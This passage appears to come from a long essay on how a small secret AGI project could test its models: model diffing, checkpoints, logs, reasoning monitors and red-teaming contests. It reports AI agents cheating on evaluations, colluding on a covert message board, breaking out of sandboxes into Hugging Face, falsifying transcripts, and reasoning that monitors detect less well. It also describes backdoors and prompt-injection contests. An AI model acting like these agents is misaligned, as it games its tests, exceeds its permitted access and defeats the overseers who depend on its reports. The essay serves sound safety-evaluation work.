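Querying the model can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to love wolves while its standing instructions described it as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with those instructions and 13% without them. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the animal they had been trained to love in everyday answers, such as stories.

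Phantom transfer, a related effect, does leave readable evidence in the training data. A teacher model with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the target. The filter includes an AI judge that knows the target and looks for subtle signs of it. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces in the remaining answers that AI judges and people could often identify, so a careful second reading can find what the first filter missed.

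In both cases, the data staff can take the easy precaution of recording which model wrote each piece of training data. Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same original model, and weak when they don't, so a project that uses its own model to write training examples for another version of that model has the most reason to worry. Most of the traits studied so far are simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can spread this way.

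### Test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions are a more ordinary concern, and one possible reason the model solved 45 of the 50 computer security problems. Searching the training data for the problems' wording can find exact copies quickly and easily, but it may miss a translated or reworded problem, or a forum post that discusses only the solution. A search that finds nothing therefore makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

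When a search of the training data finds copies of the test problems, the evaluators can correct the score by excluding them. Suppose the model solved 45 of 50 hacking problems, including every one found in the data. If 20 were in the data, it solved 25 of the 30 that it had apparently not seen, and it is a capable hacker. If 40 were in the data, it solved only five of the other ten. Its true success rate on new problems could then be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and the evaluators need to write more problems.

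The evaluators can have the data staff search the training data for text from a secret test without showing them the test. The evaluators convert every run of, say, twelve words in the test into a hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the words. The data staff hash the training data the same way and look for matches. Neither side needs to see the other's text, so a security officer could approve the exchange fairly easily.

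With only the finished model, a tester can enter the first half of a problem and see whether the model completes it word for word. An exact completion means the model has almost certainly seen the problem, but a failure shows little, because a model can have learned how to solve a problem without memorizing its wording.

### Comparing a model with an earlier copy

Checkpoints let testers ask what a stage of training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Their method has four steps:

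1. Collect 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Run each text through both copies of the model and save the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the earlier copy's activations from the later copy's, and average over the texts. For the token in position *j*, this gives *d*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ⱼ after − *h*ⱼ before), where *N* is 10,000.
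4. Turn the average difference into words, either by inserting it into the model and recording the words that the model then predicts, or by adding it to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

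Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for, without seeing the training data. With five questions per model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even when allowed 50 questions per model. The corresponding figures for detailed descriptions were 30% and 1%.

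One of the 33 models had learned to love cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent discovered this by comparing copies of the model, without asking it any questions. Comparing copies can therefore reveal a trait that a reader could not find in the training data. However, this evidence comes from only one model, whose preference was strong and simple.

Minder and colleagues found a serious weakness in their own method. The traces arise largely because every training example shares a theme, and they fade when the examples are mixed with unrelated text. Adding one part of unrelated text to ten parts of narrow data weakened them considerably. With equal parts, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that models with planted behaviours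 may be unrealistically easy to examine this way. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, but their diluted mixtures contained at least seven parts of ordinary chat to one of poison, so this method might well have missed the secret loyalty.

Researchers have tried to make the comparison more sensitive with sparse autoencoders. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes two designs. A crosscoder learns a shared set of features from both copies' activations, joined into one list. The other design learns features only from the difference between the two copies' activations, so it doesn't have to account for what the copies have in common. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning.

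Testers can also compare versions of a model without access to the weights. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of a model and tried two ways of finding differences between the replies. In the simple method, a language model described how each pair of replies differed, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into general claims. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the replies, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one version's replies. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

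This is less surprising given that both methods use only the models' replies. The sparse autoencoder is part of the model that reads the replies, so it has no access to the internals of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence against Minder and colleagues' method, which does use those internals.

Both methods detected the harmful advice from a model trained to give risky financial advice, but only the simple one detected that the model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both also detected that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

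Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to treat every user as a woman. Both methods missed this hidden assumption because it never showed in the model's replies to the 1,000 prompts. They would probably miss the secret loyalty for the same reason, since Lamerton and Roger's main models behaved almost exactly like the original on ordinary conversations. Those conversations came from the same public collection that Kempf and colleagues used.

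### When testers get only the last checkpoint

Each of these comparisons requires at least two versions of the model. Kempf and colleagues' comparison needs only query access, so the invented project could let the twenty testers run it by putting one or two earlier checkpoints behind the same interface.

Earlier checkpoints can also show a flaw more openly than the finished model. In Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor experiment, the model gave the secret response without the phrase on 21% of ordinary inputs after about 1,000 training examples and on 1% after 16,000. A tester would see the response within a handful of queries to the early copy but might need a hundred with the later one. Other behaviour can fade during training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a half-trained model switch from English to German, and the backdoor gradually weakened as they continued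 training on clean text. Someone who tests only the final model can't tell whether a behaviour faded or was never there.

Checkpoints also help testers find when a behaviour appeared. If the project saved 128 checkpoints and the behaviour is in the last one, the testers can try the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven rounds of testing identify the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. The data staff can then concentrate on a small part of the training data, if the project recorded the order in which it used the data. The search assumes that the behaviour stayed once it appeared, which is not true of backdoors that faded. It also finds when the behaviour became visible, but the cause may lie earlier. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the fixed-phrase backdoor took hold only after 640 examples.

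Finally, evaluators who can use only the latest model can't test earlier versions. Suppose the model solves 12 of 50 security problems in March and 30 of 50 in June, and over the same months the evaluators improve the software that lets it use a computer. If they can run the new software with the March copy, they can separate the model's progress from the effect of the new software. Without old copies, they can't make that comparison, apply a better test to earlier versions when somebody invents one, or investigate strange behaviour that engineers report in a version the project has since replaced.

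Souly and colleagues could resume training from the middle of a run only because the developers of Pythia, an open model, had published its code, intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. A secret project produces all of this for its own use, and keeping it requires little more than storage. Security officers would still have a reason to limit access to it, as with fine-tuned copies, because the early checkpoints predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

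## What do logs and transcripts show?

Testers can use an old checkpoint to see how an earlier model behaves in new tests, but they need records from March to know what it did that month, while engineers were training and using it.

Four kinds of record matter here. Some concern agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or command line.

| Record | What it contains | What a reader can learn | Who holds it in the invented project |
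|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run logs | The model's attempts at practice tasks, the score each one earned, and the text the scoring program received | Which habits training rewarded, when they spread, and whether training ran as planned | Training compartment |
| Test transcripts | Each step the model took during a test | Whether it earned a success honestly, and whether a failure was its own fault | Testing compartment, for its own tests |
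| Written reasoning | The working a model writes before it answers or acts | What it was trying to do, if the working is candid | Training compartment |
| Logs of internal agents | What agents did in the staff's daily work, including messages and network traffic | How they behave over days, on real systems, next to other agents | Training compartment and security officers |

Written reasoning, which developers call the chain of thought, is normally included in the other three records. It has its own row because developers often remove it before sharing a transcript, and because it can mislead a reader even when the rest of the transcript is accurate.

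### One model, three scores

METR, a research organisation that evaluates how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, where length means how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

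GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, so the result depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

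| How METR scored runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops the four cheating runs. The 30% figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those four tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs can also skew the success rate, because models tend to cheat on tasks they find hard. When METR dropped cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

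METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its judgement of the danger depended on information about the model that its own test could not provide.

A project director who receives only "11.3 hours" can't know that somebody chose a scoring rule, or that another rule gives a figure more than twenty times higher. The twenty testers in the invented project could make that choice openly, because they keep their own transcripts. But all three figures depend on the testers catching the cheating, because any they miss counts as a success. METR could use the model's unedited written reasoning to help detect cheating. The invented project's testers see only what the model did, so they might struggle to tell whether it searched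 for the answer file deliberately or found it by accident.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the records of the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

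On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another independent research group. METR and Redwood worked out from the records that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board inside a software service they all used. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

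The written reasoning helped explain why. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a general method of fooling the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive. They also expected a program to check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI had not set one up. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

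METR estimates that agents running an internal research model did about 95% of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI never intended to release it, so customers would not have seen how it behaved.

OpenAI's own records contained warnings well before July:

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"
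- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

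At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. At least two groups of staff had already seen the board. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others.

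OpenAI isn't known to forbid its safety and security staff from sharing information with each other. In the hypothetical project, the security alert would go to the security officers, the agents' notes would be in the training compartment's logs, and the evaluators would see only hacking scores. Each group could reasonably decide that its evidence was minor.

### What the training logs added

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of training and test runs. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in at least one of those runs, agents had also increasingly probed the computer environment beyond what the task required. Training had rewarded some of this behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to copy the original and got a good score.

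The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A weekly count would not have shown this change unless the incidents were sorted by severity. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour grew out of legitimate training, in which models learn to work together through an official tool.

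The reviewers knew in hindsight what to search for. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on training and test runs. OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded those monitors after studying this case, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would handle a new one.

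### Why testing agents one at a time would not have shown it

ExploitGym tested agents individually, and each had its own task and score. Someone reading the scores would have had no reason to suspect that hundreds of the agents were cooperating.

The note of 12 May became a message board because other agents shared the service, needed similar things and could read what earlier ones had left. If the agent had been alone, no one would have answered the note. Joining an existing board is also much easier than inventing one, because an agent only has to find it. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a board, the same formula that applies to rare failures gives testers who watch 100 agents about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a company that launches 30,000 has about a 95% chance.

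The group also did things that no member could do alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. Someone reading only one such agent's transcript would probably have classified it as an ordinary failure.

The length and difficulty of a test also matter. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the board as their tasks got harder and as they spent more reasoning on them. A short test with solvable tasks would have produced less of this behaviour, even with many agents running together. To look for it, a project would have to run many agents together for days, include some impossible tasks, and read the logs of every service the agents share.

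OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. But the break-in happened in a research set-up with several safeguards switched off, and a secret project with no customers would do much of its work in similar set-ups.

### What the outside investigators could and could not check

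Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free model use for their analysis. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers.

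OpenAI had assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later set contained 1,196 transcripts, from every agent that matched a simple search for the message board, and the investigators significantly revised their report after they got it. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could check this only because they had the board's messages as well as the transcripts.

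They had less luck with other questions:

- They could not query the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.
- Their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of the safeguards, and the question of how training had produced the behaviour.
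- They could not read most of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and METR can't rule out that they lied.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, and it limited direct quotations of the written reasoning to thirty. METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. One of the noted cuts concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model, which would help readers judge whether it could happen again.

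The investigators also had to ask whether the records were genuine. The agents expected somebody to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries about the commands an agent had run. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint findings, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

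OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, by which time agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, so METR can't rule out later changes to it. A project that plans to rely on its logs should write them somewhere the model can't reach, and do so before it needs them.

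Companies don't yet record such incidents uniformly. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI developers, and it wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

### An error that only the training records could reveal

Training logs also show whether engineers trained the model as intended. For example, many developers try to hide a model's written reasoning from the program that scores its practice attempts. If the program has access to the reasoning, training may reward reasoning that looks good, and the model could learn to cheat without writing that it is cheating.

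Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises Anthropic's 2026 admission that a technical error had exposed the written reasoning to the scoring program in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

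Somebody who could see the exact text the scoring program received would easily find this fault, but somebody chatting with the finished model could not, because the model's reasoning might look normal. If 8% of the episodes have the fault, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. Redwood Research estimates that a person who knew what to look for could have caught the error in a few hours. The smaller error is harder to find. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

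Redwood Research suggests an automatic check that scales better. An engineer takes a recorded attempt, changes only the written reasoning, and reruns the scoring program. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the program has access to the reasoning.

How much damage the error did is unclear. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but mainly because of other features of their training. Anthropic also placed little weight on written reasoning when it assessed the model's risks. Redwood's stronger complaint is about process: it speculates that many teams built practice tasks independently and that nobody had the job of checking all of them. Dividing those teams into compartments would make it harder to give anyone that job, and the testers who rely on the reasoning could not find the error themselves.

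### How far to trust written reasoning

Until recently, the evidence on written reasoning was fairly encouraging. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such rules in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that can't control its reasoning on request would presumably find it hard to disguise a plan there. OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor at the time, but warned that this might not last.

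It lasted until about September 2026. The Stack quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly means when testers instruct them to try. It found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

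That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds. In June, METR called GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that can see minor misconduct would probably also notice serious misconduct. METR added that if a later model showed much less misconduct, it might have learned to avoid detection. Astra breaks fewer rules in tests, and its reasoning is harder to read. It may simply behave better, and nobody has shown that it conceals anything, but its written reasoning is now weaker evidence of whether it does. METR thinks a test before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

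Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal values through the same layers several times and so can do more work between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents. Daniel Kokotajlo urged him to lead work on an industry standard, but a secret project would be bound by such a standard only if its leaders adopted it.

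Reasoning that states a plan to cheat is still good evidence that a model is cheating, and the agents in the Hugging Face case stated their plans very explicitly. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that a model is not cheating. The model may have recognised a test without mentioning it, as some do, or done the relevant thinking without writing it down. Before relying on a new model's reasoning because it showed no sign of cheating, the invented project's testers would need to learn from the training compartment whether any scoring program had processed the reasoning during training, and how often a monitor reading it had missed misbehaviour that staff already knew about.

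## What is lost when only a few people are cleared to test?

People can see a warning sign and miss what it means. At least two groups of OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents attacked anyway. So a project's safety depends on how many people look and how differently they think, as well as on how much access each person has.

### A few dozen people and their readers

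The invented project's forty testers are based on a prediction by Daniel Kokotajlo in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new frontier ability. He expects them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then judge whether the newest systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and some US executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He thinks the White House would bring in few outside experts, since each one might leak.

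No test could settle some of the decisions on Kokotajlo's list, such as whether a model that has behaved well so far is only pretending, or whether to spend time and money retraining a model so that people can follow its thinking, if the result would be less capable and the method might not work. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, then did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but based less on calculation and more on speculation. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the small group believes is aligned, perhaps because its members want to think they haven't taken huge risks.

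He proposes that companies publish what their internal models can do, along with a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored query access to every model in internal use, but nobody outside the companies would get the weights. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and the safety cases.

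These are one person's forecasts, and he doesn't derive the range from anything. For a group of forty, the range would mean between 400 and 40,000 people. Ten thousand researchers with query access would still miss anything visible only in the weights, data or logs. But they could run searches too tedious for twenty testers. Looking for a secret loyalty among 200 public figures would take about 80,000 conversations, or eight for each researcher. Kokotajlo accepts that the same tiny group would make the decisions, after hearing from more people.

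### Would openness help rivals?

One reader of the essay objected that these measures would give away a lot of useful information. Published results and employees who talk would show rivals which research directions work and help those rivals raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the better model's answers.

Kokotajlo answered part of this in a footnote. He thinks people exaggerate the downsides of openness, because China's leaders will very likely find out through spying and hacking anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The reader doubted that American companies spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on America. Another reader thought the measures should be judged as a rule for every company at once, and asked whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. Nobody in the exchange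 estimated how much faster the rivals would go.

Kokotajlo's footnote is a better answer for a secret government project than for a company, since the government's main rival would be a foreign state with spies. But it relies on one historical case, and a spy who reports that a project exists may not learn how its training works. Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would speed up the race, and changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are going about as fast as they can. Someone who doubts that rivals are going that fast has less reason to accept the rest of his argument.

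The project could also admit far fewer than ten thousand outsiders, for instance by clearing 400 people or embedding a few outside evaluators. To choose, its director would need some idea of what each additional person adds.

### What another tester adds

Suppose tester *i* finds a particular flaw with probability *q*ᵢ. If the testers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

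(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ).

The chance that somebody finds it is 1 minus this product. This is the formula for repeated queries, with people in place of queries.

Suppose the invented project's model has two flaws. It leaves out bad news when it summarises reports written in Russian, and it writes code with a subtle security hole. A tester who reads Russian has a 30% chance of noticing the omissions, and a security specialist has a 10% chance of noticing the hole. Any other tester has a 0.5% chance of noticing either flaw.

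| Team | Chance of finding the omissions | Chance of finding the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Forty security specialists, none of whom reads Russian | 18% | 99% |
| Ten people: two who read Russian, two security specialists, six others | 53% | 22% |
| Forty people in the same proportions as the ten | 95% | 63% |

The ten varied testers are about three times as likely as the forty specialists to find the omissions, because the specialists share a blind spot. The ten are much less likely to find the hole, so a project that worried only about code would be right to prefer the specialists. But replacing just one specialist with somebody who reads Russian raises the larger group's chance of finding the omissions from 18% to 42%, while lowering its chance of finding the hole by less than 0.2 percentage points.

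A real project doesn't know which flaws its model has, so it can't tell which testers it is missing. Security rules tend to make its staff more alike, because a clearance process is likely to favour citizens of one country with conventional careers. A hurried project may also hire people its managers already know.

The formula overestimates how many flaws a team will find when its members tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone on a team, because they all had the same briefing or use the same testing software, and that each member has a 10% chance of finding any other flaw. Each member then has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, averaged over all flaws. Forty independent testers with that average would find 87% of flaws. Forty members of this team would find 49%, and adding more people like them could never raise the share above 50%.

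Compartments create the same kind of limit. If a flaw shows only in the training data, thirty of the invented project's forty people cannot find it, whatever their skills. Discussion can also reduce the number of separate opinions. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's three or four members had to give a single probability for each model, and their joint judgement was usually wrong. But people who share partial clues can find things that none of them would have found alone, and the formula leaves this out too.

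### What public contests found

Public red-teaming contests offer some evidence about large groups of testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing private records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest on the same platform, with $40,000 in prizes. It covered only attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

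| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attempts | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| Attempts per participant | about 900 | about 585 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

In the larger contest, participants got every model to fail in every scenario. In the smaller one, some models did not fail in some scenarios, possibly because the models were stronger, participants made fewer attempts or the scenarios were harder.

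In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes against each of the 13 models rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If participants had been using up the available flaws, the rise should have slowed. This suggests that the 464 participants had not come close to exhausting the ways to make these models fail. The evidence is weaker than it looks because many successes were variations on the same few ideas, so new ideas could have been running out while the count continued to rise.

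These results only partly support Kokotajlo's argument for having many testers. Forty people each making 200 attempts a day could make 271,588 attempts in 34 working days, and finding one failure would take far fewer. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5% of attempts, so about 600 attempts of the same quality would give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

The quality of the attempts is harder to reproduce. Dziemian and colleagues found that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, and they warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If ten of the 464 participants had produced most of the ideas, a random group of 40 participants would include none of those ten about 40% of the time. A project could try to recruit the best ten, but it would learn who they are only after hundreds of others had also competed, and some of the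 ten might not get a clearance or want one.

In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's failure rate and the number of people who attacked it, but most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. That range is too narrow to show what a project loses by having forty testers instead of ten thousand.

Participants also knew what they were looking for. In the later contest, they could see the exact harmful action they had to cause and got feedback from judging programs on whether they had succeeded. The contests therefore measure how well people find new routes to a known failure. Kokotajlo is mostly worried about failures that nobody has described yet, and about models that hide them. A count of successful attacks doesn't show whether a crowd would notice such failures.

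Variety of background may matter more there. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses three large public exercises, including an American pilot in late 2024 that was open to all residents and enrolled 457 people, and a Singapore challenge on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. It would be hard to assemble a group like the one in Singapore if only one country's citizens could be cleared. The paper makes a case for large, mixed groups, but these exercises didn't include a small expert team for comparison, so they can't show how much the crowd added.

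### Using outsiders' findings without admitting outsiders

A secret project can benefit somewhat from the contests without showing anyone its model. Dziemian and colleagues gave their complete data to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. A project run by either government could presumably obtain the data and try the successful attacks on its own model.

This would probably work to some extent, because attacks carry over between models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks collected in the 2025 contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not part of it. Most agents broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

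The project would need to replace the data regularly, because each round of the later contest tests new models with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, followed by a larger three-week public challenge against agents as companies deploy them. Even with new data, the project would be testing its model against ideas that people had developed on other models, so it could miss a weakness peculiar to its own.

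The project could also enter its model under a false name. Gray Swan AI concealed the models' names from participants in both contests, and the 2025 contest included several unreleased models. But participants would see the model's answers, so a false name would hide who made the model but not how capable it is.

### AI systems in place of cleared staff

AI agents need no clearance, and a project can run thousands of them. AuditBench's investigator agent was already a substitute tester, though a weak one. Later experiments gave stronger agents more responsibility.

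Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It read a shared survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted.
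2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, after a monitoring program had approved the code.
4. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

The score measured how much of the room for improvement a method had used up. For one test, this is

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

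A model that improved from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The researchers combined three to five tests for each fault and gave a zero if the model failed to improve on even one, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

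Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and kept the model's general ability, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than these 28 people.

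The agents converged on similar ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Their scores still rose, and starting them from a human idea didn't improve their results. When a fault already has a good test, variety seems to matter less than being able to try things quickly. The agents produced more unusual methods when another model rejected proposals that weren't new enough. In long test conversations, the unusual method worked much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

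An agent of this kind can reduce a fault only after somebody has found it and written a test for it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults among the cases their agents can't handle. Finding such faults is a large part of the job of the forty people in the invented project.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

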